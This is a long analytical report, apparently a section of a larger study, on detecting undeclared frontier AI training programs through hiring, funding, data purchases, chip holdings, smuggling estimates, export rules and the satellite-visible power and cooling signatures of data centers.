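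The hardest companies to classify are probably the "neolabs", start-ups that put scientific breakthroughs ahead of products and are led by researchers, often from large AI developers. According to the venture-capital firm Leonis Capital, cited in Sina's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 neolabs since 2024, and most of the labs have no revenue. Another investor, Radical Ventures, counts more than 40 that have raised $40 billion. The difference suggests that people use the term loosely. Some neolabs want to build general-purpose models, while others work on robots or scientific research, but an outsider may see little more than the founders' names and the size of the funding round.

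By comparison, the established frontier developers have raised nearly $400 billion in total, according to Radical Ventures. By a rough calculation, few neolabs could afford to match their training runs. The hardware estimate quoted earlier was about 200,000 H100 chips running for three months, or roughly 440 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $870 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The average neolab in Leonis Capital's count has raised about $790 million in total. A few have raised several times that, so the list of the largest matters more than the average.

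Funding is probably most useful for ruling companies out. A start-up that has raised $50 million and has no rich backer almost certainly isn't training a frontier model. A start-up that has raised $5 billion could be training one, but it could also be building data centers.

A search for venture rounds can miss AI programs funded by a parent company or a state. Of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, Google DeepMind and Meta pay for their models from corporate budgets, so the search would find at most three. DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer financed, did not appear on the list of billion-dollar rounds until 2026, more than a year after its R1 model made it famous. A military program might never raise money from investors.

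### Data purchases

Data purchases are the least well documented of these signals. Companies announce some agreements to license text and advertise some data-labeling jobs, but nobody seems to publish a count of the companies that buy training data, so any likelihood ratio for data purchases is a guess.

Ordinary companies probably buy data often. A company that fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it a little further for one task, needs good examples of that task. For a legal assistant, it may license court filings and pay lawyers to write sample answers. A search company licenses news articles to quote them, and pays people to judge whether its results answer the question. A bank testing a customer-service chatbot may hire people to grade thousands of replies without training any model.

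Small developers may have more reason than large ones to buy unusual data. The venture-capital firm NEA argues that freely available models have reproduced every major architectural advance of the past three years, so a new laboratory needs a more lasting advantage, such as specialized data that no rival can assemble. NEA invests in such companies, so it may overstate their prospects. But if start-ups follow its advice, a purchase of rare medical or engineering data is at least as much evidence of a specialist as of a frontier developer.

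Frontier developers' use of data labelers often doesn't show up in their job adverts. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles for human data work at xAI, but no dedicated labeling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They note that these three also use many human labelers, but usually hire them through contractors or recruit them less publicly. An analyst searching for labeling adverts would therefore have found only one of the four developers.

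Suppose that 80% of frontier programs and 20% of other AI companies buy training data. If every purchase were public, the likelihood ratio would be 4. But if outsiders learn about only a quarter of the frontier programs that buy data and half of the other companies that do, they see purchases by 20% of frontier programs and 10% of other companies. The ratio falls to 2 because frontier developers keep more of their purchases secret.

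The amount and variety of data a company buys should distinguish frontier AI developers better than whether it buys data at all. The developer of a general-purpose model may want chemistry problems, medical records and software projects, while a company making a legal assistant has little use for that mix. Another possible sign is that a company buys many reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks and receives a score. Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds such environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that makes very realistic settings for long tasks.

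But companies can use these environments to train small models too, and a frontier developer can buy less data by collecting much of its text from the public web and making its own training material. OpenAI was recruiting researchers to work on training methods that use simulators, synthetic feedback and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or working with copies of itself. Finding no data purchases is therefore very weak evidence against the existence of a frontier program.

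### Ranking companies and asking questions

The table applies the rates from this section to the same 10,000 AI companies, 20 of which run frontier programs. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Indicator | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any job advert mentioning AI | 20 | 7,984 | 1.25 | 0.25% |
| Adverts for work on very large training clusters | 14 | 299 | 23 | 4.5% |
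| Round of at least $100 million | 12 | 388 | 15 | 3% |
| Round of at least $1 billion | 10 | 40 | 125 | 20% |
| Visible purchase of training data | 4 | 998 | 2 | 0.4% |

No indicator in the table would justify telling a regulator that a particular company is probably training a frontier model, but some would help a lot in deciding which companies to look at first. An analyst with time to investigate 50 companies would find, on average, 0.1 frontier programs by choosing companies at random, and ten by choosing the 50 that had raised a billion dollars. Multiplying the ratios in the table together would overstate the evidence, because ambitious, well-financed companies tend to hire, raise money and buy data at the same time.

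These signals are also easy to collect. One person can read a company's careers page in an afternoon, and funding databases already cover thousands of start-ups. Analysts can use these signals as a first filter and reserve more expensive methods, such as studying satellite images, for the companies that remain.

The signals can also come early. A start-up usually has to raise money before it can pay for chips, and it needs cooling engineers while a data center is still being planned. Job adverts can be surprisingly specific. Denain and Hutcheson inferred from OpenAI's adverts that it was developing a portable, battery-powered device with a camera and its own AI chip. OpenAI had already said publicly that it was working on hardware, so the adverts only added details to a known project.

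Hiring and funding data are most likely to help identify undeclared programs at private companies that raise money openly but say little about what they train. For a program inside a ministry or a large conglomerate, an analyst may find no funding round or recognizable job advert.

When the analyst finds a start-up with $2 billion, a few dozen researchers and no product, the sensible next step is to ask what the money is for. The company may say that it is training small models for robots, or that it has reserved 50,000 chips from a cloud provider. The second answer would give the analyst something much more concrete to check.

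## What chip holdings add, and where chip counts mislead

A start-up that has reserved 50,000 AI chips could begin a very large training run, which it could not do with only money and researchers. Every frontier program needs chips in such quantities, few organizations have that many, and a handful of companies make most AI chips. A large holding therefore distinguishes frontier programs from other companies much better than hiring does, and in one respect better than funding does. But many ordinary businesses also need chips in bulk, and outsiders seldom know how many an organization has.

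*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms because they can detect it, deny it to people and count it. The same properties help an analyst, because a chip can only be in one place and someone has to manufacture, ship and install it, while people can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost invisibly.

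### How many chips a training run needs

The number of chips, N, that a training run needs is

N = C / (p × u × t),

where C is the training compute in FLOP, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice (its utilization), and t is the length of the run in seconds.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs

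10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 H100s. If the start-up's 50,000 chips were H100s, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time. That is above the American reporting threshold but less than a sixth of the 10^27 FLOP that outsiders guess a current frontier run uses.

Newer chips and number formats reduce the number of chips needed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The table assumes 90 days and 40% utilization throughout.

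| Training compute | H100s, 16-bit | H100s, 8-bit | B200s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 1,600 | 640 |
| 10^26 FLOP (US threshold) | 32,000 | 16,000 | 6,400 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 160,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP (current frontier run) | 320,000 | 160,000 | 64,000 |

The 8-bit columns are optimistic, because developers usually run parts of the calculation at higher precision. Still, an analyst who knew a run's exact size could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of up to five. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, roughly three times what the 16-bit formula gives.

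The formula is most useful for ruling organizations out. An organization with 2,000 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP and about forty to perform 10^27, and no plausible improvement in utilization would make it a frontier program.

### Why few ordinary companies have enough

The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch AI estimate that ChinaTalk cites. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 of them, so at most 625 organizations could have enough chips for one at the same time. The true number must be much smaller, because the largest cloud companies each hold far more than 32,000. There is no such limit on how many companies can post job adverts.

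Suppose, again for illustration, that among the same 10,000 AI companies, 19 of the 20 frontier programs control at least 32,000 H100-equivalents, owned or rented, and 60 other companies do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 158 and precision is 24%. Both are only slightly better than the illustrative figures for raising a billion dollars, which were 125 and 20%.

Lacking the chips is much stronger evidence against a frontier program than lacking a billion-dollar funding round, because a rich parent company or a government can replace venture capital, but there is no such substitute for chips. Half of the 20 programs had raised no billion-dollar round, so the absence of one only halved the odds. Only one of the 20 lacks the chips, so their absence divides the odds by about twenty.

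That advantage depends on being able to see the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset, compiled from public sources, of more than 500 systems that each had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they began operating. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of all such systems. If outsiders could see 15% of large holdings, finding no chips would lower the odds of a frontier program by only about 14%. A chipmaker or customs service with better records could conclude much more from finding none.

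Those records are useful because the industry is concentrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the few companies that can design AI chips, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the few that can manufacture them. ChinaTalk counts chips from Huawei and nine other Chinese designers, but Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of their combined computing power.

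The threshold also has to rise over time, as it does for training compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. That would be enough for more than 3,000 organizations to hold 32,000 each, so a holding of that size would then be weaker evidence of what its owner was doing.

### The hedge fund with 10,000 chips

The best-known case in favor of counting chips is High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek. In 2022, an analyst screening companies by industry would have had little reason to examine it. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares, as many funds do, and had no venture funding that might have attracted attention.

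High-Flyer's chips were much more unusual. According to its co-founder Liang Wenfeng, the company had 100 graphics processors in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, only four other companies in China had that many, all of them major technology companies.

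Ten thousand A100s are equivalent to about 3,200 H100s, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out the following year. A search for Chinese companies with this capacity would have found five, and only High-Flyer would have been a surprise.

Strictly speaking, flagging High-Flyer as a frontier AI program in mid-2022 would probably have been a false positive. It did not found DeepSeek until 2023, and Liang has said that it wanted the computing power to find a way of describing the entire financial market. Trading firms often run their own data centers, so the chips had a good commercial explanation. But High-Flyer had the chips to run a frontier program about a year before it decided to start one, so the error would have been useful to an analyst who wants early warning.

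One success is also weak evidence about the method. High-Flyer is famous because DeepSeek later succeeded, and companies that bought thousands of chips but just kept trading shares get little attention.

DeepSeek's later history shows how a chip threshold can miss a capable developer. The company reported that it trained its V3 model with 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. About 1,300 chips could supply those hours in 90 days. At 40% utilization, the training comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. Yet CSIS considers DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

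DeepSeek needed more chips than its final run used, since researchers also use chips for experiments and failed attempts. But outsiders disagree about how many it had. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800s, and would have had good reason to conceal any H100s, which American law barred from China. If SemiAnalysis was right, the 60,000 chips were equivalent to about 28,000 H100s, just short of the 32,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

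### Large holders with no frontier program

Cloud providers are the most obvious false positives. They buy hundreds of thousands of chips and rent them to thousands of customers, most of whom don't train large models. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, an analyst needs to know who controls chips as well as who owns them, but rental contracts are usually private.

Other companies hold large fleets only to run finished models. Chip counts can also mislead because chips differ in speed. *The H20 Problem*, by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), objected to plans to let three Chinese firms receive more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. IFP described the order as over six times the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest computing cluster in the world at the time. But the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of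 an H100, so the whole order is equivalent to about 195,000 H100s, roughly the size of one Colossus.

That conversion can mislead in the other direction. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, which matters when a model is answering users, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that work. An analyst estimating how many customers a company could serve should not discount H20s by 85%, though the discount makes more sense when looking for a frontier training run. In either case, the chip count measures only capacity, and an analyst needs evidence from inside the data center to tell whether the chips are used for training or serving.

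A reseller can look like an enormous AI company if an analyst counts its chip purchases without checking where it keeps its servers. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed most of it on to China. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. An analyst who counted its purchases would have flagged the wrong organization, although the chips were worth tracking.

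Some buyers are harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. If the chips were H100s, they could perform about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is a lot for an appliance company but less than 1% of a current frontier training run.

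Export controls also encourage stockpiling. A company that expects to lose access to a chip next year may buy three years' supply now, however it plans to use the chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s, a similar variant of the A100, in the year or so before the United States banned both in October 2023. Some of those chips may have sat in warehouses for months. A rival government that mistakes such a stockpile for a training run may respond by accelerating its own program.

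National cloud projects raise a similar problem. Sastry and colleagues note that governments are investing in domestic computing capacity and subsidizing access for certain sectors. A public service with 50,000 chips might divide them among hundreds of universities, hospitals and small companies, none of which gets enough for a large run. The same government could give all 50,000 to one laboratory for three months. The number of chips working on one job is more informative than the total, but a purchase record cannot show it.

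### Estimating smuggled chips

The discussion so far assumes a reliable chip count, but even the total is very uncertain for the chips most likely to support an undeclared program. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of what Epoch AI estimates to be China's total computing power, and about as much as xAI had at the time.

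Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways, by counting chips that left the legal supply chain and by counting chips sold to buyers in China. The two counts should roughly match, because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

To estimate diversion, the researchers added up public allegations from indictments and journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their median guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about 25% of diversion is detected, but they considered rates from 10% to 80%. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

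The largest entries show how uncertain the starting figures are. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of hardware was diverted but explicitly traces only $510 million to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing processors, roughly 50,000, may be in China or may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

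The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024, some selling dozens of chips a month and others thousands. The model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor, which brings the median estimate to 700,000 chips.

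The two medians are close, but the estimates are not fully independent. A few cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that journalists saw on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors traced from Supermicro. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging simulated values from each, which narrows the final range. If both estimates share an error, the published range is too narrow.

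Epoch AI borrowed much of the resale method from a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The table compares the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not covered | not covered |
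| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (taken from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The two 2024 figures derived from CNAS differ because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as an H100, while Epoch AI adjusted for CNAS's assumption that about a third were older and slower. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024 is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of recent chips. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more B200s than ChinaTalk does.

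A single case can shift these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news broke. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP on the 16-bit formula, so the uncertainty is several times larger than the program an analyst might be trying to find.

### How much computing power China has

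ChinaTalk also estimated the total computing power available to Chinese organizations, including chips they rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
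| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino worked from the demand side, estimating how much computing power China would need to train and serve its known models. The estimate also came to about 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. A count based on known models would also leave out any unknown program. In principle, hidden programs would show up as a supply figure well above the demand figure, but with ranges this wide, only an enormous gap would be noticeable.

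A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted at 16-bit precision, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if they counted at 8-bit precision.

Some of the counted chips may be useless for a frontier run. ChinaTalk did not subtract burned-out chips, and Nvidia will not repair smuggled ones, so a large cluster of them could be hard to maintain. Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, because of communication delays. A commenter reasonably disagreed, since a developer can run the whole job in the foreign data center and needs little more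 than a connection to supervise it. Restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be the larger obstacle.

### Chips hidden from a treaty

Treaty designers need to know how many chips a determined state could hide. *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement under which the United States and China jointly track AI chips and keep them in monitored data centers. The group thinks the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

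The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. The 98.5% figure therefore corresponds to the pessimistic end of the range.

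These estimates assume that the United States carries out the plan competently, but recent smuggling gives some reason for doubt. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's computing power, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is rough, because smugglers sold to many buyers rather than to one secret program, and no treaty was in force. It still suggests that the 98.5% figure depends heavily on controls that do not yet exist.

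By the 16-bit formula, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or five times a current frontier run. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, the same amount of computation would be about 4% of the leading run three years from now. So the same hidden stock could support a frontier program or fall well short of one, depending on when the agreement starts and whether it slows everyone else down. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because American analysts might have plenty of ambiguous evidence about such a project, mixed in with similar evidence about hundreds of innocent sites.

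Better tracking would reduce the uncertainty. CNAS proposed that the United States require chip owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of import. Inspectors would then know which chips had gone missing and who had bought them.

### What data-center operators now have to check

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually legally rent American chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data center operators that only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls hardly concerned them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions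 in Data Center Operations* (2025).

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a license when advanced chips are destined for a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data center operators and chip exporters must therefore investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Ownership and the amount of computing power trigger the requirement, even if a customer shows no sign of training a frontier model.

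Earlier in the year, BIS had set similar conditions for selling certain chips to China itself. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), recipients must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. The main concerns are organizations on US prohibited lists and those with ties to foreign militaries.

The threshold in the November rule is far too low to single out frontier programs, and most customers above it will be doing ordinary work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100s, which could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or roughly one four-hundredth of the compute in a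 current frontier training run.

A low threshold does make the rule harder to evade. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule combines the computing power of data centers that operate as one system, so a customer cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips at each of several linked sites. The rule also applies when an operator imports chips for another purpose and later starts supplying such customers. Operators that were already supplying them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

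BIS removed one large group of false positives by exempting commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. These systems need many chips but, in the agency's view, do not pose the same threat to national security. However, a customer could describe a training cluster as a recommender system, and an operator who checks only the customer's ownership could not detect this.

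The rule should still produce information that analysts have lacked. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would answer. BIS may now get part of that figure from license applications, customer by customer, but the applications will probably reveal little about a program that uses Huawei chips inside China.

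## Power demand, heat and buildings as signs of large AI sites

A program that runs on Huawei chips inside China may never need an American license, but it still has to power and cool the chips. At frontier scale, this takes equipment that satellites can photograph. Outsiders can therefore often find and measure a large site without the owner's help, though many sites with the same equipment have nothing to do with frontier AI.

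### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. The 32,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would therefore draw about 42 MW.

That figure comes from Nvidia's specifications for a server, so it leaves out the rest of the site. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its public tracker of AI data centers, adds 14% for other computing equipment. This brings the power needed for all computing equipment (IT power) to 47 MW. Cooling and electrical losses add about 20% at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, so the whole site needs a capacity of 57 to 66 MW.

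Newer chips need less power for the same work. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW of IT power and the computing power of 1.11 million H100s, which works out to 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For 8-bit training on new chips, the table uses that figure, and for 16-bit training on H100s, it uses Scher and Thiergart's figure plus the 14%. The estimates are again based on 90 days and 40% utilization.

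| Training compute | IT power with H100s, 16-bit | IT power with new chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 5 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP (US threshold) | 47 MW | 14 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 240 MW | 70 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP (current frontier run) | 470 MW | 140 MW |

The two columns differ by a factor of more than three, so no single number of megawatts corresponds to a compute threshold. Any such number also goes out of date as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 47 MW today would need less than 12 MW in three years.

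The largest sites have enough power for a current frontier run in either column. Epoch AI's list starts with Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic and has 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 comes next, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (636 MW) and DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia (473 MW). Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips.

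### How an outsider measures a site

Epoch AI usually begins with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or an entry in another database, and then looks for the site in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

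Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation that connects the site to the grid. The cooling equipment sits around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. A warehouse may be just as large, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that it typically has only trucks and loading areas around its edges.

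The cooling equipment gives the best visual estimate of capacity, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. An analyst identifies the type of unit, counts the units and calculates

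IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

The researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at one building of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion of three gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling (4.4 kilowatts of heat removed).

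Results are seldom that close. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of it, although the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data. They expect 80% of their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When they mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

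Permits and power equipment provide a check on estimates of a site's power demand. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies normally need an air-quality permit that lists how many they will install and how powerful each one is. Companies often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly buy fewer, in which case the generators' total capacity understates the site's power demand. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power demand of each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

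The first Colossus site, also in Memphis, shows how these sources can be combined. The local utility published a satellite image marking two substations, an 8 MW one and a planned 150 MW one. A third appeared in later images. Because it was about as large as the second, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This was consistent with the utility's announcement that xAI would receive 300 MW in all. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

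Colossus got power from gas turbines as well as the grid. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, although xAI had permission for only 15. The company removed some after residents complained, and a satellite image from October showed 12. An analyst who relied on the permit would have underestimated how much electricity the site could generate.

Images taken over several months can reveal a site before it operates. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show the clearing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so an analyst who spots the clearing may have a year or more of warning.

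Images can also show that a company's account is wrong. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

Infrared images help to show whether a finished site is running, but not what kind of computing it is used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to check whether a site is running. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be sharp enough to show useful details of buildings.

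| Observation | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new foundations | A site already in operation | Whether the owner is building a data center, a warehouse or a factory |
| Many large cooling units | An ordinary warehouse | Whether the heat comes from AI chips, other computers or another industry |
| Rows of backup generators | Very little | Whether they could run the whole site |
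| Substations and gas turbines | A load greater than their combined capacity | Whether a neighboring site uses some of the power |
| Steady heat all day | An empty or unfinished building | What the equipment inside is doing |
| IT power below 14 MW | A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at that site alone, with today's chips | A longer run, or one spread across several sites |

### Counting the lookalikes

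*America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November, that identified 403 hyperscale data centers (the largest class) in the United States. The researchers estimated that these sites used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025. That was 1.8% of American consumption, or an average of 23 MW per site.

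Guidi, Dominici and colleagues built the list by combining records from several sources and checking them against satellite images, according to the study's preprint, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). To count as hyperscale, a site needed a capacity in the tens of megawatts, a large enough footprint and an operator that was either a major cloud or content company or a landlord serving such companies. The list is incomplete, since its sites account for an estimated 56–82% of the electricity that American hyperscale data centers use.

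The median site on the list had a capacity of 36 MW, including cooling. A training run on 32,000 H100s needs 57 to 66 MW, so more than half of these sites were too small for one. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 403 sites were large enough and that ten of those hosted frontier programs. Applying the power threshold would raise precision from 2.5% to 6.7%. The threshold's likelihood ratio would be only about 2.8, because 140 of the 393 ordinary sites would also pass.

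Few AI companies control tens of megawatts, and in the earlier illustration, having a large site had a likelihood ratio of about 21 among them. The claim that energy signatures discriminate better than hiring or funding is therefore much stronger when screening companies than when comparing large sites.

Most large data centers do ordinary computing. WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* reports a United Nations estimate that AI accounts for about 20% of data centers' energy use. The rest goes to uses like storage, websites and business software. Hyperscale sites are also a small part of the industry. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covers 2,132 American data centers, which it puts at 78% of the country's data centers, implying a total of about 2,700.

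Cryptocurrency mines are another large group, and neither American count includes them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites official figures for 137 mines in the United States, totaling 10,275 MW of capacity. They average 75 MW, nearly twice the 39.9 MW average of the hyperscale sites, and the largest reach 500 MW. Mines also run around the clock, so electricity records alone would not distinguish them from AI data centers. Guidi and colleagues describe the mines' hardware and cooling as different, so good images may help tell the two apart.

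Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw large amounts of power day and night. So do some hospital and university campuses. An analyst can identify many of these from their buildings, but someone with only a list of large electricity customers would flag them all.

The size of a building relative to its cooling equipment is more informative. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and can fit in roughly 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual.

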